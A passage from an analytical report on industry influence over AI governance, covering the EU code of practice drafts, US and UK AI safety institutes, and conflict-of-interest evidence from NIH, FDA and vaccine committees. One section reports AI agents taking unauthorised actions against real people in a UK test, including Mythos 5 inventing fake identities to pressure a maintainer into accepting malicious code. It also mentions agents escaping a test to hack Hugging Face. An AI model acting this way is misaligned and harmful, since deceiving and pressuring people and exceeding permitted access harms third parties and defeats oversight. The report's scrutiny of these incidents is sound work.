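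Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop too. When the Commission published the third draft in March 2025, it said the chairs planned to invite them, along with businesses that build products on the models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, recalled hearing at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible. An opinion article in Euronews (2024) had warned the previous August that the extra workshops would let providers dominate, so the chairs' independence would be crucial.

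The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in the journalist Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that everyone had been equally able to take part, and "through the same channels". But the Commission's own announcement had offered providers workshops "in addition to" the meetings open to all, which is hard to reconcile with his statement.

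### What the critics could document

The April investigation combined published records, confidential lobbying papers and interviews, some of them with people it did not name.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Providers had their own workshops | The Commission's announcements |
| Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for a weaker rule on discrimination | Lobbying papers that the two companies gave to EU governments |
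| Consultants who helped the AI Office also had ties to providers | Mostly the consultants' own announcements |
| Other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops | Unnamed sources |
| The consultants summarised written comments for the drafters | Unnamed sources |

The identical wording shows that the two companies either coordinated or copied from the same third text, perhaps a trade association's. The drafters could have mistaken a single argument for two independent ones, though the wording is not evidence of anything improper.

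The consultants were Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and other technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

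How much the ties matter depends on what the consultants did, which is the least well-documented claim in the table. If they only arranged meetings, they could hardly have affected the text, but if they condensed hundreds of comments into summaries, they could have given some arguments more prominence without anyone noticing. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman.

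A more serious allegation came at the end of that month, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. A company that sees a late draft alone can ask for changes when nobody else can object. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until he retired that year and may well have been in a position to know, but the article cites no document or source for the claim.

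### Two provisions, followed through four texts

Whether companies weakened the code depends on what happened to particular clauses. The table tracks two of the most disputed ones. Both apply only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Testing by outsiders before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient independent expert testing" |
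| Second draft, December 2024 | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four, with discrimination on an optional list | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four, with discrimination among the examples to consider | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one, or the provider can find no qualified evaluator |

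The law firm DLA Piper (2024) listed the six risks in the first draft: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and discrimination. The number fell from six to five only because the second draft treated automated research as part of losing human oversight. The removal of discrimination was a substantive change, which Google and Microsoft had requested.

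The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required model providers to assess the risk of discrimination, and gave the use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems" as an example. One such system would be hiring software built on a general-purpose model that marks down women's CVs. Under the third draft, the provider could leave discrimination out of its assessment. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) said that a provider that had not selected a risk could argue that it need not share information about it with businesses using the model, such as the hiring software's vendor.

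The final code is stricter than the third draft on this point but weaker than the second. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to list the risks that their model could pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and images of child sexual abuse. Signatories then decide which of these risks are systemic, and a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider in the example could reason that older and smaller models also mark down women's CVs, and not consider discrimination any further.

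The think tank interface called outside testing arguably the most contentious measure in the whole process. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft asked for the AI Office and suitable third parties to do "sufficient" testing before deployment. The second draft narrowed this considerably, and the chairs printed their reasons beside the clause. Some participants had wanted stricter rules, while others had wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers had objected that there were few qualified assessors and that the clause might in effect require approval before every release.

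Neither JTC 21 nor the WHO published explanatory notes like these. The notes let readers see that a clause had changed partly because companies objected, and judge whether the objection was a good one. For instance, the shortage of assessors was a reason to allow for providers who searched for one and failed, but not to let providers skip the search.

Under the third draft, providers would need outside assessment unless the model was safe enough to do without it, which reversed the earlier presumption. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft weaker overall but found that it made outside assessment harder to avoid. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, complained that the drafters had cut back external audits. Both views are defensible, because the third draft included more outside assessment than the second but allowed exceptions that the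 first had not spelled out.

The final code kept the presumption but narrowed outside review from the provider's whole risk assessment, as in the third draft, to tests of the model. Outsiders might therefore measure how well a model plans a cyberattack without reviewing the provider's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The exemption for "similarly safe" models also has a weakness. A company may compare its new model with one that was on the market before the code appeared, even if no outsider tested the older model, as long as the company has no other reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. This probably matters little for new flagship models, because a model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the older one on the relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk.

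### Other clauses moved both ways

Other changes also went against companies. The second draft suggested that outside researchers testing a released model could publish their findings after 60 days' notice. The final code generally forbids companies from delaying publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. It also gives some of these researchers access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do.

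Other parts of the text became looser. The second draft had companies review their safety frameworks at least every six months, but the final code requires a review every 12 months unless something important changes sooner. The third draft dropped the numerical and other indicators for measuring compliance. It included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office, which the final code does not have. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) points out that the EU's existing whistleblower directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

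Companies pushed hardest on copyright, according to an unnamed non-profit representative in the April investigation. The second draft required companies to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third called for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The investigators also say a ban on copyright-infringing uses became "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. This somewhat overstates the change, because the second draft already had a separate measure on infringing output, which called only for "best efforts".

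The changes fit the claim that companies influenced the code, but not that they controlled it. Companies got discrimination removed from the mandatory list and won looser duties on copyright. They failed to make outside testing voluntary, although they had fought the requirement throughout. Soder and Prović judged the final text more prescriptive than earlier international frameworks, such as the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

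Companies' complaints are a poor guide to how strict the code is. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, said that the final version still imposed "a disproportionate burden". But companies have a reason to complain about almost any rule. Nemitz and Oueslati recall car makers who called new emission limits unachievable and then met them.

### Law, sincere agreement and pressure from Washington

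Lobbying is one possible reason why discrimination was removed from the list, but there is also a possible legal reason. The code explains how to comply with the Act, so it cannot add to the Act's duties, and the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models. AI systems discriminated long before these models existed. But the Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had read the Act too narrowly. The definition of systemic risk also refers to harm to fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals mentions discrimination.

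The Act did not change between December and March, so it alone cannot explain why the same chairs included discrimination in one draft and removed it from the next. However, the AI Office had already shown some doubt in the second draft, where a note said the list of risks might belong in the office's own guidelines because the definition had to apply to every provider, not only signatories.

The chairs required outside testers, although companies had a good legal argument for making them optional, since the Act's recitals allow for internal or external testing. So legal limits don't explain the code's treatment of outside testing either.

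The chairs may also have agreed with the companies about discrimination. When the final code appeared, the safety chairs published a statement urging the Commission to apply the systemic risk duties only to dangers "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If that was their view all along, they were already inclined to grant what Google and Microsoft wanted on discrimination, but on outside testing the companies were asking them to give up something they thought important. This would explain why lobbying seemed to work on discrimination and not on outside testing, though no record of the chairs' discussions is available to confirm it.

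The American government opposed the code too. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could kill AI, and in late April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the code was too burdensome. The letter came six weeks after the third draft, so it could not have caused the changes in that draft. The chairs finished the final text after the letter arrived, and it was stricter in some respects.

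Europe's own priorities had also shifted. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a code caught between a law from the previous Commission's term and a new Commission that wanted simpler rules and a more competitive industry. In February, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The timing makes it hard to separate the Commission's wishes from the companies'.

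### The power to refuse

Providers had a unique advantage because they could decline to sign the code. A civil society representative told the April investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The Commission therefore wanted a text that large companies would accept, and the companies knew this. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that because signatures became the measure of the code's success, companies could try to weaken it by threatening not to sign.

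The threat was weaker than it looked, because a company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. The Commission can also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU without any company's consent, unless a qualified majority of member states' representatives rejects this. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to underuse its bargaining power. But making a voluntary code official over the companies' objections would have been awkward for a Commission promising lighter regulation.

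The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole code, many of them small European firms. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, announced its decision in February 2025, five months before the final text existed. A company that decides so early is unlikely to change its mind over a concession on one clause. Apple was on the reported list for the provider workshops but does not appear among the signatories either, so both companies could help shape a document they never agreed to follow.

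### The red lines of 2019

An earlier EU drafting body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, included people from industry. The Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018 and asked them to write ethics guidelines. They came from universities, civil society and companies such as Google and IBM. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who counted only four ethicists in the group, described its work in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out in April 2019.

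Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an AI researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their proposals included bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens' behaviour. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, the former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and some other members then insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

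This is one member's recollection, which is harder to check than the claims about the code of practice. The red lines were already gone from the first draft the group published, in December 2018, so no public text shows what they were or who objected. In that draft, the group gave a more neutral explanation, saying that its members could not agree on how serious the concerns were. Bergmann's part in the work also suggests that people from industry did not all take the same side.

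The guidelines were not binding, and the same expert group soon revived one of the red lines dropped from them. In June 2019 it recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring. The Act does not restrict autonomous weapons, because it exempts military uses of AI.

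## How independent are AI safety institutes?

JTC 21 and the code of practice both relied on outside experts to negotiate a text. An AI safety institute relies on government staff who test models, so nobody can pack its meetings or outvote its members. A company that wants to influence an institute can refuse to hand over a model or hire the scientists who tested the last one. A government can cut the budget, replace the director or withhold the results. The most serious publicly known interference in 2026 came from the White House and affected both the British and American institutes.

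### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help write guidelines on testing and managing AI. Its members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities and civil society groups. Membership gave the companies regular contact with the people writing the guidelines, but they had no vote on the findings of the institute's own tests.

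The institute gained access to unreleased models through separate agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

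The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can find out what a model can do when it does not refuse.

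The NIST centre has a lot of access, even though it cannot require companies to provide any. But NIST did not explain in its announcement when the centre may publish its results, or whether a company can read a report and ask for changes first, and those terms matter a great deal for the centre's independence. NIST also calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Its small staff must therefore keep the companies willing to cooperate, help them improve their products and judge how dangerous those products are.

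The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over that month but resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Fall had worked for the Navy's research office, the Energy Department and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. A department official indicated that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. If so, little can be inferred from his resignation about outside pressure, though it left the centre poorly placed to resist any.

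President Trump then ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director.

That month an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The story also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is better documented, because members of Congress were already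 asking about it in August. It also seems to have preceded the reported request, so the new reporting line probably didn't cause it.

### When political control helps industry

Political control of an agency differs from capture by industry because elected leaders and their appointees decide what the agency does, which is normal in a democracy. Voters can remove a president who neglects safety, but not the head of a company.

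However, the results can look the same from outside. Suppose the centre finds that a new American model can break into the software that runs power stations. The company might want to suppress the report to avoid losing customers. The White House might want to suppress it because it would help foreign hackers or embarrass a president who has promised that America will lead the world in AI. Either way, the public sees no report. If a government has made the industry's success its own goal, the company may not need to lobby at all.

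Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure might lead the centre to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money. ABC News reported that it receives $10 million a year, the same figure Araujo and colleagues gave for 2024–25, when the institute had about a dozen staff and agreements with only two of the five companies it now tests.

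No public evidence shows that companies asked the centre to stop publishing, so the case does not meet the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a company could also prefer a voluntary testing centre to a regulator that can fine it.

The administration has also acted against the commercial interests of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it does not simply serve them. Over the summer it banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model because officials worried that users could get around its safeguards (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It later restored access. By July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

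The centre's earlier publications show how politics and access can affect what it publishes. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) usually worked. In September 2025 the American centre, under its second name, published a harsh assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, finding them less capable and less secure than American ones.

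Publishing the assessment of DeepSeek took little independence, though the assessment may well be correct. The centre did not need the company's cooperation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and the finding suited an administration that wanted American AI to win. The report on Claude is better evidence against capture, because it criticised an American company that could have refused to submit its next model.

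### How Britain's institute lost access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of a government department. According to ABC News, its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which implies around $80 million a year. Companies can't threaten to withdraw that money, because the government provides it.

The leading AI companies control the models that Britain's institute needs to test. For almost three years they voluntarily gave it access, but that arrangement partly broke down in September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving the institute a legal power to demand models would require legislation.

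| Date in 2026 | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | OpenAI's Astra | The institute tested it in the week of its release |
| Early September | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it to selected American organisations without submitting it to the institute |
| Late September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House reportedly asked the companies to hold them back until American agencies had tested them |
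| 11 October | New models in general | The administration reportedly dropped its request |

Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones. The company said it was working with the American government to give more organisations access, including some abroad. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with companies, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the American government would become the only one to review the most advanced models.

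On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the three models that the companies had launched two days before Politico's report. Astra may have avoided the restriction because American agencies had already finished with it.

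The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access to new models after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of September.

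The clearest known case of refused access therefore had more to do with the American government than with a company trying to avoid scrutiny. A British law requiring access might not have prevented it. If Britain ordered Anthropic to hand over a model that the American government had forbidden it to export, the company would have to break one country's law. Britain could ban the sale of untested models, but that threat would have put little pressure on Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, which it was not offering there.

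Members of Parliament had started to question the voluntary system before Politico's report. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah raised an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In October the government announced plans to change some legislation on AI security, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), but in mid-November the institute still depended on goodwill.

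### Does voluntary access make an institute cautious?

Araujo and colleagues found that some analysts worry the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that embarrasses a company may not get access to that company's next model, so even honest staff have a reason to soften a report.

Suppose an institute hopes to test a company's next ten models. If a harsh report lowers the chance of receiving each one from 95% to 85%, the institute should expect to lose one test (10 × 0.10). A director who cared only about public safety would still publish a finding that the current model could help someone make a biological weapon, but she might reasonably keep quiet about a smaller flaw and ask the company to fix it. This caution would mostly hide moderately bad results, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the omissions.

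Companies also have a reason to keep submitting models to the British institute. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a company that withdrew would have to find such flaws itself. Withholding a vulnerability from publication until the developer has fixed it is sensible, but the public sees little of fixes made in private. A shortage of critical reports is therefore only weak evidence that the institute has been timid.

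The AI Security Institute's early practice looks cautious. In May 2024 it published test results for five models but identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed. It has named models more freely when it didn't need permission. It recently compared the cyber abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

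The institute's reports on a test in July 2026 count against the claim that it avoids upsetting companies. Its security team had noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise and found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

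Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted this finding in the news. But the case is an imperfect test of independence, because the institute also had to explain why its own exercise had reached real people. It acknowledged that it had partly enabled the behaviour by giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the August report. The American restrictions explain the decision better than retaliation does, since the White House's request covered OpenAI too. The institute also kept publishing afterwards. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it described replaying the scenario and finding that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic published its own assessment alongside that report and called the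 model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute has also criticised the whole field. On 30 November it posted its directors' letter to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning is unwelcome to companies that promise to build such systems safely, but it is easier to publish than criticism of one company because no single developer has a special reason to retaliate. Warning of danger also strengthens the case for the institute's own budget.

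### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Both institutes have recruited from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano, who became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. In Britain, the chief scientist Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the chief technology officer Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction, leaving the institute in February 2025 and joining Anthropic.

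Evaluators who have built large models know where problems are often missed and which of a company's excuses to disbelieve. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. But the lower pay gives staff a reason to leave, and those who hope to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Staff who came from AI companies may also keep their old colleagues' assumptions even if they expect no reward, as in Kwak's account of cultural capture.

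These moves show only that companies have opportunities for influence. To find out whether the moves affect evaluations, a researcher would need to know what each evaluator concluded and where they worked before and afterwards. Pham-Kanter had comparable information about FDA advisers, but institutes mostly attribute their results to a team rather than to individuals.

Staff at AI safety institutes are subject to largely the same conflict-of-interest rules as other government employees. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department. The department normally keeps these declarations private, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, an evaluator still owns shares in a former employer. Civil servants who leave for a company may need approval, and the government can impose a waiting period or a temporary ban on lobbying. In the United States, it is generally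 a crime for federal employees to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, recently took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In her September letter, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. ARIA doesn't evaluate companies' models, so the case is not evidence that Anthropic has influenced the AI Security Institute. The case would matter more if the institute followed Cavanaugh and Camilleri's advice to develop a research programme with ARIA.

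They also want the institute to help Britain's AI testing firms grow, for instance by helping them qualify as trusted suppliers. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This role would give the institute a new interest in the firms' success. If it later found that a popular commercial test missed dangerous behaviour, it would have to criticise firms it had helped to promote.

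### Company employees and outside evaluators

Evaluators also depend on developers' current employees to explain how a model was trained or which internal tests it failed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

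The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as security details, even from an evaluator it has invited. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees become more guarded, an evaluator could learn less about a company's models even if it keeps its formal access to them.

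## Does excluding experts with industry ties improve advice?

AI safety institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, because few people elsewhere have built a large model. In drug regulation, the government and the industry it regulates also want the same experts, which McComas (2005) called the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists*. Many of the 92 FDA advisers McComas studied seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts of interest. The advisers were judging a system that had appointed them, so their view needs some independent support.

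Excluding an expert removes both a possible bias and some knowledge. Most studies of drug advisers and guideline panels couldn't measure the two separately, but the economist Danielle Li did so for a different kind of expert panel.

### Bias and knowledge on grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives most of its research money to projects scored by committees of working scientists. A reviewer knows most about applications in their own field, but may also want that field to get the money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that reviewers were better informed but more biased about applications in their own field, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of their bias.

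*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of the study, covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. Li measured intellectual ties rather than financial ones, counting a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it even if they get no grant. Li therefore matched each application's title to papers the applicant published around the time of the review, too early for the grant to have affected them, and counted how often other scientists later cited those papers.

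Reviewers, like everyone else, cite good scientists more, so a simple comparison would make their quality look like favouritism. To avoid this, Li used the difference between the committees' permanent members, who serve for four years, and their temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants looked similar on paper, so a difference in their success probably came from the reviewers' influence.

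Each additional permanent committee member related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3%. Li attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, an advantage about equal to that from a modest improvement in the application. But the committee's decisions also followed quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member knew the applicant's field. A weak applicant could therefore do worse with a related reviewer, who was better at spotting the weakness.

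To weigh the two effects, Li simulated what the committees would have funded if they had treated related applicants like all others. About 2,500 applications would have changed places, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives the loss as around 3%.

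That is a small loss, and it depends on accepting citations as the measure of good research. The differences between committees were much larger. In the draft, between a quarter and a third of committees were less likely to fund applications that scored better on this measure. An agency might improve its decisions more by finding out what was wrong with those committees than by changing its rules on who may review whom.

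### How much bias is too much?

Li's paper includes a model that helps show how far her result might extend. In the model, a reviewer who can judge a project's quality advises a committee that cannot. The reviewer gets an extra personal benefit if a project in their own field wins, and the committee knows this when it decides whether to follow the advice.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. A project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80, and the committee could spend the money on other work worth 50. The average project is worth 40, so without good advice the committee should reject it. An impartial reviewer recommends projects worth more than 50, while a biased one uses a lower cutoff.

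| Reviewer's extra benefit | Recommends projects worth more than | Average worth of recommended projects | Should the committee follow the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65 | Yes |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | It makes no difference |
| 40 | 10 | 45 | No |

Mildly biased advice is still useful, but a committee does better to ignore advice that is too biased. The reviewers in Li's study were biased only by a fondness for their own subject. A vendor's employee who advises on whether to require outside tests of hiring software has a salary at stake, and their employer may have told them what to argue. Li's finding therefore supports keeping an academic whose former student now works for a vendor, but only weakly supports keeping the vendor's own staff.

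The model assumes that the committee cannot check what the reviewer tells it. If the vendor's employee provides test results that others can reproduce, the committee can use them no matter how biased the employee is.

### The FDA's limits on waivers

*FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009) says that Congress capped the FDA's conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007 after bad publicity about the agency's process. Psychiatric News reported that the FDA could still grant waivers to members with "essential expertise", but that a policy it adopted in 2008 limited them to interests below $50,000.

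The vacancy rate for committee seats reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year, the last before Congress lifted the cap, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. The cap may have contributed, but so could slow appointments or experts' reluctance to give up the time. Pink Sheet expected the looser law to help fill seats without changing much else. Waivers did remain rare, so we can't learn from the years after 2012 what would happen if many advisers with ties came back. The main evidence on what the committees lost is still Cooper and Golec's finding that expertise fell after the 2007 law.

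Just before the law took effect, the FDA commissioned a study of whether it could find equally good experts without industry ties. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 standing members on their publications, years of experience and citations. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, compared with 0.31 for those without. But the size of a member's financial interest, typically about $14,500, was unrelated to their score.

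The team then looked for replacements for 17 of the members who had waivers. It found 70 candidates whose scores at least matched the average for members with waivers, but their published disclosures suggested that many would need waivers too. Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative" and warned that recruiting one would cost more and could delay decisions.

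Six consumer, medical and science groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They told the FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, Drug Store News (2007) reported. Neither side had tested its claim, because nobody had asked the 70 candidates whether they would serve. If a quarter of them had been willing and free of ties, they could have filled the 17 seats, though perhaps not with the right specialities. The index also measures a general academic record, so it cannot show whether a less eminent statistician would have judged a particular drug worse.

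How hard an agency looks for experts without industry ties also matters. According to GAO, the FDA recruited advisers before 2007 through official notices, brochures at scientific meetings and word of mouth. GAO thought wider outreach might have found more candidates without conflicts. Asking current advisers to suggest colleagues is especially likely to produce more people with the same ties.

### The removal of the American vaccine committee

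The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. According to KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all of its members on 9 June 2025. In a statement reprinted in ACSH's *Radical Transparency or Spin?*, Kennedy promised to restore public trust. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000 that had found weak enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules, and claimed that most members had received "substantial funding" from drug companies.

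Two months later, *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reported figures for 99 ACIP meetings. Kanter and Lurie had each led earlier studies of financial ties on FDA committees, and Lurie had campaigned for stricter disclosure, so they had no obvious wish to play down the problem.

| Average share of ACIP members at a meeting who reported | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
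|---|---|---|---|
| Any conflict of interest | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research funding | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
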